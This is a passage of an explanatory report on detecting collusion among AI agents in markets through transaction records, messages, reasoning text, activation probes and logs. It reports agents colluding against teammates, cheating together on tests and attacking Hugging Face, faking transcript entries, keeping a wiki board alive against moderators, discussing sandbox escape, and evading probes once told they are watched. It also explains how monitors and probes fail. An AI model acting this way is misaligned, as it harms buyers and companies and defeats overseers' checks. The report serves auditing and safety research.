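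The score also mixes different kinds of conduct. In one game where sellers could not message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with a buyer to ask $40 while the buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of $52. That game scored 9. Arranging a trade privately may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but every deal in Project Deal also came about when a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. An auditor has to look at who is talking to whom, because an agreement on price is much more suspicious between two rival sellers than between a buyer and a seller.

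### Talk and action in the same experiment

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents said separately from what they did. The agents worked in teams, so colluding meant working against the team's shared goal.

In one task, the agents divide software jobs, or "tickets", among themselves. Each agent has skills and spare time that the others can't see. After several rounds of messages, each agent claims at most one ticket. The team gains points for each claimed ticket, with more for urgent ones. It loses points for the effort involved and for any ticket that two agents claim. Other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

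Nakamura and colleagues define a group of agents, or coalition, as collusive if its choices cost the team at least some chosen amount, Δ:

team's score without collusion − team's score with the coalition's choices ≥ Δ.

The first term is in theory the best possible score, but language models often score lower even when they cooperate, so the researchers use the score from normal operation instead.

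A coalition can also take more than its share without lowering the team's score. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which here means how much more it would have earned from its best alternative if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. Then

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

In this invented example, A and B form a coalition and have told C and D that all the good tickets are taken.

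| Agent | Points earned | Points from its best alternative | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B (coalition) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. If the team normally scores 30, its total of 22 is also 8 points short. But the numbers would be the same if C and D had misjudged the tickets on their own. The auditor needs the messages to find out that A and B misled C and D.

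To score the messages, Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. They averaged its ratings over three different prompts. Combining the two measures gives four possible results:

| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions do not favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages look clean | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

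The researchers tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two members of a team a private channel and compared these teams with teams that had only a public one. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They tested nineteen models.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
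| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Correlation between the two measures | −0.24 | −0.14 |

With only the private channel, the two measures disagreed for between 9 and 13 of the 19 models. With the added instructions, both measures rose for at least 11 models, so they disagreed for at most 8. The correlations are close enough to zero that chance could easily explain them, so there is no sign that the models with the most suspicious messages gained the most.

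The two measures disagree partly because any rise in coalition advantage counts, while the message score has to rise by a full point. A rise in 11 models is also weak evidence that a private channel makes models collude. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise for about half the models by chance, and for 11 or more about a third of the time. It would rise for 15 or more only about 1% of the time.

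Some of the apparent hidden collusion may just be good teamwork. In Nakamura and colleagues' example, one agent privately tells another which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates. A pair that can do this will clash less often than its teammates, and so have lower regret, without intending any harm. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. Their example from the instructed version is much more suspicious, because one agent proposes steering the others toward heavy work so the pair can avoid it.

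The judge's scores may also partly reflect writing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its message score did not change, while models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier and more willing to coordinate. An auditor who uses a judge model should test it on honest but wordy agents before trusting its scores.

### Plans that came to nothing

Agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that did not benefit them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Sometimes they lacked the means, as in the hospital task, where one agent distributes supplies and the others run departments. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without hurting the team. Coalitions of departments alone had regret of 0.2 to 0.32 on a normalised scale, meaning they left a lot of reward unclaimed. Coalitions that included the supplier had regret of only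 0.02 to 0.08. Their teams did about as well as an honest team, so an auditor who checked only team results would have missed the collusion.

Other colluders hindered each other. In the ticket task, some tried to influence their teammates by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, the colluders all went for the same ticket, and their regret rose by a factor of more than 2.6. In a separate test, telling a pair to maximise its joint reward produced a larger advantage than urging it to deceive and manipulate. The coalition with the most incriminating messages may therefore have done less damage than one with milder messages.

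Widely believed lies did not always do much harm. In the meeting task, several agents repeated a false claim that one colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, but the team's score was less affected. When each liar lied about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the lies, but the team's score fell more.

Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. In a marketplace, the auditor would have to find out, and message logs can help. The last section's screen of 4,950 pairs produced about 248 false flags when every agent was honest. If only 20 pairs had exchanged private messages, applying the same 5% test to just those pairs would produce about one false flag. The auditor would still miss agents that negotiated where nobody keeps a log, or that hid their agreement in innocent-looking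 text.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were cheating together on tasks that OpenAI wanted each to do alone. The case involved no trading, but investigators could compare the agents' messages with transcripts of their actions.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The agents' tasks were hacking exercises, many of which had been made impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat found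 one another.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, so an auditor who counted every user as an attacker would have misclassified about 500. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

Since the agents chose their own names, METR identified them by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated from the results that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Names alone could be misleading, as when METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and discovered on its third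 visit that it was an agent's name.

The messages and chains of thought were most useful for showing why the agents acted. METR concluded that when the agents attacked a company that might hold the answers to a test, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check. Judged by the agents' actions alone, the attack would have looked like an attempt to steal the answers, and it would have been very hard to work out that they were trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

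Messages also explained actions that would otherwise have looked like mistakes. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer. METR could also trace who gave orders. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. METR could not determine how much this coordination helped. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

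About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, and most lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. It saw no messages in which agents reported succeeding at more ambitious fakes, though it did not search for them thoroughly. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, when agents probably had enough access to OpenAI's systems to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, partly because they had little reason to.

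The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, but not the ordinary mistakes.

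### Posts on a dormant German wiki

The researchers who found a second message board worked outside OpenAI and had much less to compare the messages with. The board was on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In late August 2026, researchers led by Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found that AI agents had been exchanging messages there since May. They published their findings in September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

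The researchers reconstructed about 18,000 posts. According to TechSpot, their published dataset lists 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names between 11 May and 2 July. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* instead gives 3,700 names. The number of agents may differ from both counts of names, because an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. METR could resolve such cases with transcripts.

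The researchers inferred from several clues that the agents were OpenAI's, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. ICT Business puts the share at about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits. That makes a common source likely, but Azure has many other customers. OpenAI employees had also visited the site after the activity, though they could have been investigating someone else's agents. Together the clues make a good case that the agents were OpenAI's but do not prove it. Before the findings came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed. On 10 September, Axios'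 *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still described the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's".

The agents' purpose is less certain. The researchers believe the agents were completing timed research tasks on the web and sharing the answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, likewise describes "some sort of web research benchmark". The posts show that agents offered one another answers, but not how many agents used them. Someone with access to the submitted answers could check whether unusual mistakes on the wiki later appeared in many agents' submissions, since agents working independently would rarely make the same one.

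Some of the agents' actions are visible on the wiki itself, where every post is also an edit to somebody else's site. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, one agent posted the name of a page to try if the current one disappeared, and agents created backups. Together, the messages and edits are good evidence that the agents were trying to keep the board going. In other posts, agents discussed ways to attack the wiki or impersonate its moderators, but this does not establish that any agent tried. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know everything the agents did. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description, citing its own analysis.

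Volunteer researchers have since kept finding other sites where AI agents had gathered, according to Axios.

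## Does looking inside agents catch what transaction records miss?

OpenAI let METR's investigators read what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written to themselves, which allowed METR to explain why they attacked. Market auditors usually lack this access, and they may be unable to tell from prices and sales alone whether two agents each fear a price war or have both misjudged demand.

An auditor can look inside an agent by reading its reasoning text (chain of thought) or by running an activation probe on the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. Some probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But in most of those tests, researchers had instructed the agents to collude, and the scores fall sharply when the test controls for that instruction.

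### Collusive prices with honest reasoning

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether agents that collude also give false accounts of their pricing, which an auditor might catch by checking them against sales data. They put nine language models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each run, copies of one model set prices for two or three competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its total profit, and had to reason step by step before naming a price. Lee and Park told the agents to pursue long-run profit, and in some runs added that a lower price might win customers from a competitor.

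Reasoning text is faithful if it describes what really drives the agent's behaviour. To check this with two firms, Lee and Park had another model list every claim of cause and effect in the text, such as "my rival's price affects my demand". They then looked for the same links in the data, mainly by testing for Granger causality, which means that past values of one quantity improve predictions of another. For example, an agent's text might link its price to its rival's price, its demand and its profit. If the data support only the first and third of these links, but also show one between demand and profit, the two lists share two of four links, an overlap of 0.5. Lee and Park also checked whether the shared links ran in the same direction. They compared the model's lists with 40 of the original texts and found that 119 of its 137 links were correct and that it had missed nine.

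The researchers separately tested whether agents were honest about their intentions. They labelled each round's text as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, and its price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. Intent divergence measures how much the mix of labels differs between text and prices, from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap.

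In the table, the profit index comes from the three-firm market and the other columns from the two-firm market.

| Model | Profit index | Overlap of links | Shared links in the same direction | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
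| Four other open models | −1.57 to −0.55 | 0.58 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

The models that earned the most from high prices were not the ones with the least faithful text. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices. Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on that test but had the second-lowest intent divergence. Across the 48 runs with three firms, the correlation between collusion and faithfulness was 0.25, which could be chance. It would have to be negative for unfaithful text to help an auditor detect collusion.

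That makes sense, because an honest account can describe collusion that makes buyers overpay. An agent might truthfully write that its rival has held its price at $1.90 for 50 rounds, and that it will hold its own price too because a cut would start a price war.

Lee and Park tested whether unfaithful reasoning is a sign of collusion. They did not have a monitor read the reasoning text and judge whether the agents were colluding, so their experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the claim in their subtitle that monitoring this text "cannot detect" collusion. They write that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone, but that nothing about the reasoning's structure would prompt the regulator to look.

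Two agents that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral under the labelling rule, so a low intent divergence doesn't necessarily mean that an agent admitted anything in its text. The test for links has a similar problem because it depends on prices changing. In a representative three-firm run, Sonnet 4.5's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there, while GPT-5's collapsed and recovered. An agent that watches its rivals closely and holds its price because they hold theirs could look unfaithful just because prices didn't change.

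The two-firm profits also appear to be on the wrong scale. Lee and Park give a competitive profit of 0.183 per firm and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but the market they describe yields 0.223 and 0.337. This would explain why Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.04 under one set of instructions when the maximum should be 1. If Lee and Park used their stated profits throughout, the correct average for Sonnet 4.5 is 0.79 instead of 0.98, GPT-5 falls from 0.56 to 0.30, and Haiku 4.5 falls from 0.37 to 0.08, which is barely above competition. The three-firm scale looks right, but those results rest on only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, and Sonnet 4.5's profits varied widely between runs.

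Reasoning text can also leave out what matters. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models mentioned their use of hints planted in the prompt less than 20% of the time. Newer models may be worse. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Auditors therefore can't assume that a method will work on GPT-5's successors because it worked on GPT-5's reasoning text.

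### How a probe scores agents and groups

A probe doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to write. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to recognise colluding agents as follows:

1. Run many conversations, some with colluders and some without, and save each agent's activations.
2. Rescale every number so that its average is zero and its typical spread is one.
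3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents.
4. Score a new agent by multiplying its activations by those weights and adding up the results.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but this example uses two. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with activations of 2.0 and 1.0 scores 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 2.2, and one with −0.5 and 0.5 scores −0.1. The first agent's higher score means its activations are more like those of the colluders in the training data.

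Since collusion involves several agents, the auditor has to combine their scores. Suppose four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.3. The simplest rule, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score, 2.2. The result would be the same if the second agent had scored zero, so it doesn't show whether one agent or two look suspicious. Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0 − (−0.1) = 2.1. This works well if exactly two agents are colluding, but an auditor rarely knows how many to expect.

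Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid that assumption by trying every possible group of suspects and choosing the one with the highest value of

(average score inside the group − average score outside it) ÷ √(1/number inside + 1/number outside).

In the example, the top agent alone gets 1.44, the top two get 2.1 and the top three get 1.44, so the rule selects the top two.

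Rose and colleagues also tried methods that use more information than a single score per agent. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are. Sorted Concatenation joins all the agents' activations in order, from the most to the least suspicious agent, and trains a second classifier on the result. In their experiments, no single method was best for every kind of collusion, and they argue that none is likely to be.

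### From committee votes to card counting

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose. They trained the probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In the collusive version of each scenario, two of the agents have instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two sets of new tasks.

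One set covers six kinds of sabotage and manipulation, including approving bad code and talking up a stock. The other is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, so that the partner knows when to bet more. The two agents agree on a new code before each game.

On four open-weight models, the probes perfectly separated collusive from honest committees. In blackjack, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read only the table talk could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of similar codes. When Claude Sonnet saw examples from the committee task instead, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. This is the best case for looking inside agents, because the agents' messages were designed to look innocent.

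The other tasks were harder. On one model, Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. That result is uncertain because the set has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is already a rate of 2.8%. An auditor would probably also catch less than 38%, because the researchers could pick the best method after seeing the results, while an auditor would have to choose one in advance.

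Since these colluders had all been told to collude, Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents that hadn't been. These agents played a checking game much like the one in *Sticky Collusion*, where two agents judge each other's work but can't send enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by accepting work anyway. Sorted Concatenation detected these rounds with an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment with 0.64. The other three methods were at chance, between 0.49 and 0.51.

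Reading the agents' explanations would have helped even less. Claude Sonnet 5 found reasoning about the collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. If the agents just judged badly, there was no collusive intent for either method to find.

### The instruction or the decision?

A probe trained on agents told to collude might have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by running NARCBench's scenarios with new kinds of agents. Committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model, discussed each choice for four rounds and then voted. The researchers ran 1,000 collusion attempts, plus hundreds of discussions in which agents resembled colluders in some respect but were not colluding.

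The most important additions were the refusers, agents that received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. If a probe detects collusion, refusers should score like honest agents.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe the way Rose and colleagues had trained theirs. Its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, compared with 19% of agents that had no special instructions.

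The researchers then trained a stronger probe, with refusers included among its honest examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. To find out what it was detecting, they deleted the instruction and the private messages from each agent's context and rescored the agent's own public replies. The AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe was apparently detecting the instruction when it appeared without the sentence about declining.

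Results from agents that were given the colluders' prompt but did not act on it support the same conclusion. The stronger probe flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the target, compared with 90% of the attempts in which they acted.

Mohsin and Rahman also ran discussions in which every selected agent received the collusive instruction with a note that it could choose whether to go along. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on this group can't distinguish the two by detecting the instruction, since all of them received it. The table compares the three probes. The first three rows are AUROCs, and the last is the share of collusion attempts caught before the vote.

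| Test | Trained as in NARCBench | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction deleted | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against those that chose to refuse | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false positives | 6% | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain information about the decision, but the probe that detects it misses more than half of the attempts. More training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private. That would be a serious problem in a market, where buyers' and sellers' agents have to coordinate on every deal.

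The deletion test is imperfect because it gives the probe a kind of input it never saw in training, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Deletion also had a weaker effect on two larger models and on a code-approval task, where AUROCs were still 0.75 to 0.80 afterward. But the results for the refusers, the idle colluders and the free choices all suggest that the stronger probe mostly detects the instruction.

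An auditor needs to know whether a probe detects an instruction to collude or the collusion itself. Suppose an operator tells its pricing agent to fix prices and the agent declines. A probe that detects the instruction would flag the agent anyway. The flag would be useful evidence about the operator, but it would not show that anyone fixed a price. An auditor who can see the agent's instructions doesn't need a probe to find them. The probe is most useful when the instruction is hidden, for example because an attacker slipped it into a web page that the agent read.

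### Other reasons for high scores

Timing also inflates the scores. NARCBench scores a committee's discussion after the vote, when the result is already in the data. Mohsin and Rahman found that the rule "flag the committee if anyone voted for the target" had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a probe. The rule detected nothing before the vote. Scores for language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote. In a market, a probe that works only after prices have risen may add little information beyond the prices themselves.

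The comparison with text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so there was nothing for a reader to find. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option every agent had argued for in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger probe's 86% reflects its access to information that was never in the public discussion, including the instruction, so it is little evidence of how well the text monitors read.

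Only about one in seven of the silent attempts succeeded, with every colluder voting for the target. The public record therefore mostly missed collusion that had not yet done any harm. An auditor may still want to know about it, since the same agents could succeed next time.

Agents can also acquire a collusive goal through training, and here the results for probes are better. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on replies from agents that had colluded, with the instructions removed, and another on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. All the agents then received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other never did. The stronger probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although it had been trained only on colluders that had instructions.

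The probe could have been responding to some other feature of the training replies, such as their tone, and the test covered only ten scenarios. The alarm cut-off that had given 1% false positives on the main benchmark now flagged every collusive group, but also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The probe trained on free choices had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. An auditor would have to recalibrate either probe on honest agents from the market being audited.

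Agents can also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that someone was monitoring their internal state, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the probe's cut-off recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade the probe, which could be much harder to catch.

The two teams disagree about how openly agents collude when nobody has told them to. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published runs of the same checking game that Rose and colleagues had adapted. The probe performed at chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues ran the game themselves and found almost no mention of collusion in the agents' explanations. The teams looked at different runs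 and different parts of the text, so both may be right. An auditor should therefore try the text classifier first, since it costs less than a probe, and keep investigating if it finds nothing.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Two agents can also communicate without text if one model passes some of its activations directly into the other's input. The activations are a list of numbers, so no message log would show them in readable form. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, because it avoids generating long messages. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that used 50–80% less text this way and ran three to seven times faster.

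Kaur and colleagues tested whether a marketplace could detect a bidding cartel that communicates through lists of numbers. In a simulated auction, some agents had instructions to keep bids low. The researchers searched in advance for a list of numbers that made a low bid more likely, and delivered it from one cartel member to another before the recipient bid. They also told the recipient to infer its partner's strategy from what it was about to receive. On three of the four models tested, the share of low bids by cartel members was 56 to 63 percentage points higher than with independent bidding, and revenue was 11 to 12 credits lower per auction. The fourth model responded much less.

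Their monitor first learns what honest exchanges look like and measures how unusual each new one is. It then checks whether the exchange changed the receiver's bid by comparing that bid with one from a matched run in which the numbers were blocked or replaced. For example, suppose that after receiving the numbers, an agent would bid $100, $110 or $120 with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, for an average of $104. If the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60% when the channel is blocked, the average is $115, so the exchange lowered the average bid by $11. A final check looks for internal features that rarely or never appear in honest exchanges. An exchange reaches the highest alert level only if it exceeds the cut-off on all three checks in turn.

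The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same kind of model and 0.854 when they ran on different kinds. The lower figure matters more for a market where agents come from several developers. Different models represent information differently, so Kaur and colleagues had to train a translator for each pair, using only honest exchanges.

Both figures overstate how well a marketplace could detect an unfamiliar hidden channel, because they include agents that colluded in ordinary text as well as those that used activations. The experiment also used a planted, fixed code, so it doesn't show whether agents would develop a code themselves or whether the monitor would catch it if they did.

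Most of the monitor's success came from the comparison with the matched run. In a separate test with 25 to 100 bidders and only hidden-state collusion, that comparison alone had an AUROC of 1.000 in every setting, while the two checks based on unusual activations scored between 0.50 and 0.67. The results are better evidence for re-running agents than for reading their activations. To use the method, a marketplace would need to run the models itself and repeat each suspicious decision under the same conditions.

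Agents cannot exchange activations through a service that accepts only text, so this threat mainly concerns agents that share a host. The host is also best placed to monitor or block the channel. Agents still have to submit their bids in public, however they communicate, so a price screen might detect the fall in revenue.

### The case for each kind of evidence

Transaction records have the advantage of showing harm. A buyer who overpaid has lost money, whatever reasoning led the seller's agent to its price. A marketplace can also use the records to compare prices across agents from many developers without access to any of their models. An auditor can apply a new test to the records months later, even one that nobody had thought of when the transactions took place.

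Transaction records often fit several explanations and may not show who is responsible. Lee and Park, who recommend price audits as the main safeguard, acknowledge that these audits may not show which agent is responsible for high prices.

Evidence from inside the agents could help with both problems. A probe can score each agent separately before any agent acts. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, a live alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round that the instruction to collude arrived. The rule that tries every group identified exactly the colluding agents. However, both results depend mostly on which agents had received the instruction. If agents had drifted into collusion without one, the alarm would have had much less to detect.

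Access is the larger obstacle. A marketplace or regulator can't see the activations of a closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, so its developer would have to run the probe or give an auditor access. Each model also needs its own probe. If agents from three developers appear to be fixing prices together, all three developers would have to cooperate before anyone could combine the probes' scores. Storing the activations adds to the cost. The raw activations from Mohsin and Rahman's simulations took up about 120 gigabytes.

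Reasoning text is easier to store and read, but an outside auditor still needs the operator or developer to hand it over. A company under investigation has little reason to do so voluntarily, and the auditor would have to check that the text was complete.

For now, internal evidence is probably most useful for narrowing down cases already flagged from transaction records. The price screen in the earlier example flagged 8 colluding pairs and 247 innocent ones. If the probe trained on free choices kept its error rates, it would flag about four of those colluding pairs and two or three of the innocent ones. More than half of the remaining flags would be correct, but the probe would miss half of the colluding pairs. Those error rates come from simulated committee votes, however. None of these studies tested a probe on agents that keep prices high without being told to, which is where auditors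 most need help.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. Re-running includes forced-deviation tests as well as matched runs with a channel blocked.

| Evidence | Access needed | Coverage | Cost | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction records | Marketplace, payment company or public blockchain | All recorded deals, across companies | Low | Who paid whom, at what price, and whether buyers lost money | Shared costs and other innocent causes look like collusion, and the agent responsible may be unclear |
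| Messages | Marketplace, messaging service or operators | Only the channels that someone logs | Moderate, since long logs take time to read | Offers, threats and plans | Agents may not act on what they write, or may use code or an unlogged channel |
| Re-running the agents | Working copies of the agents, with their instructions and history | A few selected cases | High, since each question needs new runs | Whether rivals punish a price cut, or whether a message changed a bid | Agents may notice the test, or behave differently from the originals |
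| Reasoning text | Operator or developer | Agents whose text someone keeps | Moderate | The motives and plans that the agent wrote down | The text may omit the real reason, and honest text can accompany collusive prices |
| Activations | Developer, or whoever runs the model | Only models with a trained probe | High, since each model needs its own probe and calibration | Signs of a collusive goal in a particular agent, possibly before it acts | The probe may detect the instruction instead of the decision, and its cut-off may not suit a new market |

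## What makes a record fit to audit, and does auditing deter misconduct?

Transaction records are useful to an auditor only if they are complete and nobody has tampered with them. METR had rare access to OpenAI's systems and still could not rule out well-hidden fakes in the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A market auditor must also connect each agent to the party that controls it, and each payment to whatever the buyer received. Good records make misconduct easier to detect, but whether they deter it depends on what an offender stands to gain and lose.

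### What to log, and how to find gaps

Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms log three kinds of data by default: messages between agents, with their timestamps and routing; actions such as bids, prices and calls to other software; and every time an agent reads from or writes to memory. The memory log matters because two agents that share a file can use it to fix prices without sending a message. In Cahyono's checking game, pairs often kept colluding after the reward stopped, unless they also lost their memories. Idowu and colleagues did not test their proposal.

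The log should also identify the model and instructions behind each deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that an operator who replaces an agent's model could change how it bargains without leaving any sign in the protocol's records. An auditor who later re-ran the agent would then be testing the wrong model. The log should record the agent's steps as well as the result. Rhodes and Kang argue in *Proof of Execution* (2026) that a plausible final output does not establish that an agent acted correctly when it queried regulated data or changed stored information.

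Colluding bidders can each look normal on their own, as in the auctions that Xu and colleagues modelled. The auditor therefore also needs rivals' logs, with shared auction numbers and synchronised clocks so that the entries can be matched.

An operator under investigation may leave the worst entries out of the records it hands over. *Market tallies* (2026), a theoretical paper on the information that efficient trade requires, points out that checking reports against a total calculated from them is pointless, because the two will always agree. The check needs an "informational anchor", meaning evidence from an independent source. Suppose an operator hands over 940 receipts and a summary listing 940 sales. If the card network processed 1,000 payments to it over the same period, 60 receipts are missing.

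### Protection from alteration

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a log that makes later changes detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint calculated from its data. Any change to the data produces a different hash. If an agent later changes the price in entry 1 from $9 to $6, the hash stored in entry 2 will no longer match, and anyone with a copy of the log can discover the mismatch by recalculating the hash of entry 1.

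However, an agent that controls the whole log could change entry 1 and recalculate every later fingerprint. To limit this, the operator can send the latest fingerprint to the marketplace every hour, or post it on a public blockchain. The agent could then rewrite at most an hour of history without detection. These copies wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never logged, so the software that writes the log should be outside the agent's control.

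The other party to a conversation can supply part of the evidence. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) has the recipient's system sign a receipt when it admits a message for processing, identifying the message, the recipient, the policy applied and the time. In a price-fixing case, the receipt could show that an agent's system had admitted a rival's proposal before the agent raised its price, but not that the proposal caused the increase. Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that 19 agents on the board behind the Hugging Face attack published keys for signing messages after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, but that METR found one that acted on a signature it had never checked.

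### The parties behind an agent

The ERC-8004 registry records the wallet that controls each agent, but that wallet does not have to belong to a verified person or firm, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes. A marketplace could instead verify each operator's identity once, let the operator's agents trade under pseudonyms, and disclose the identity only to an auditor.

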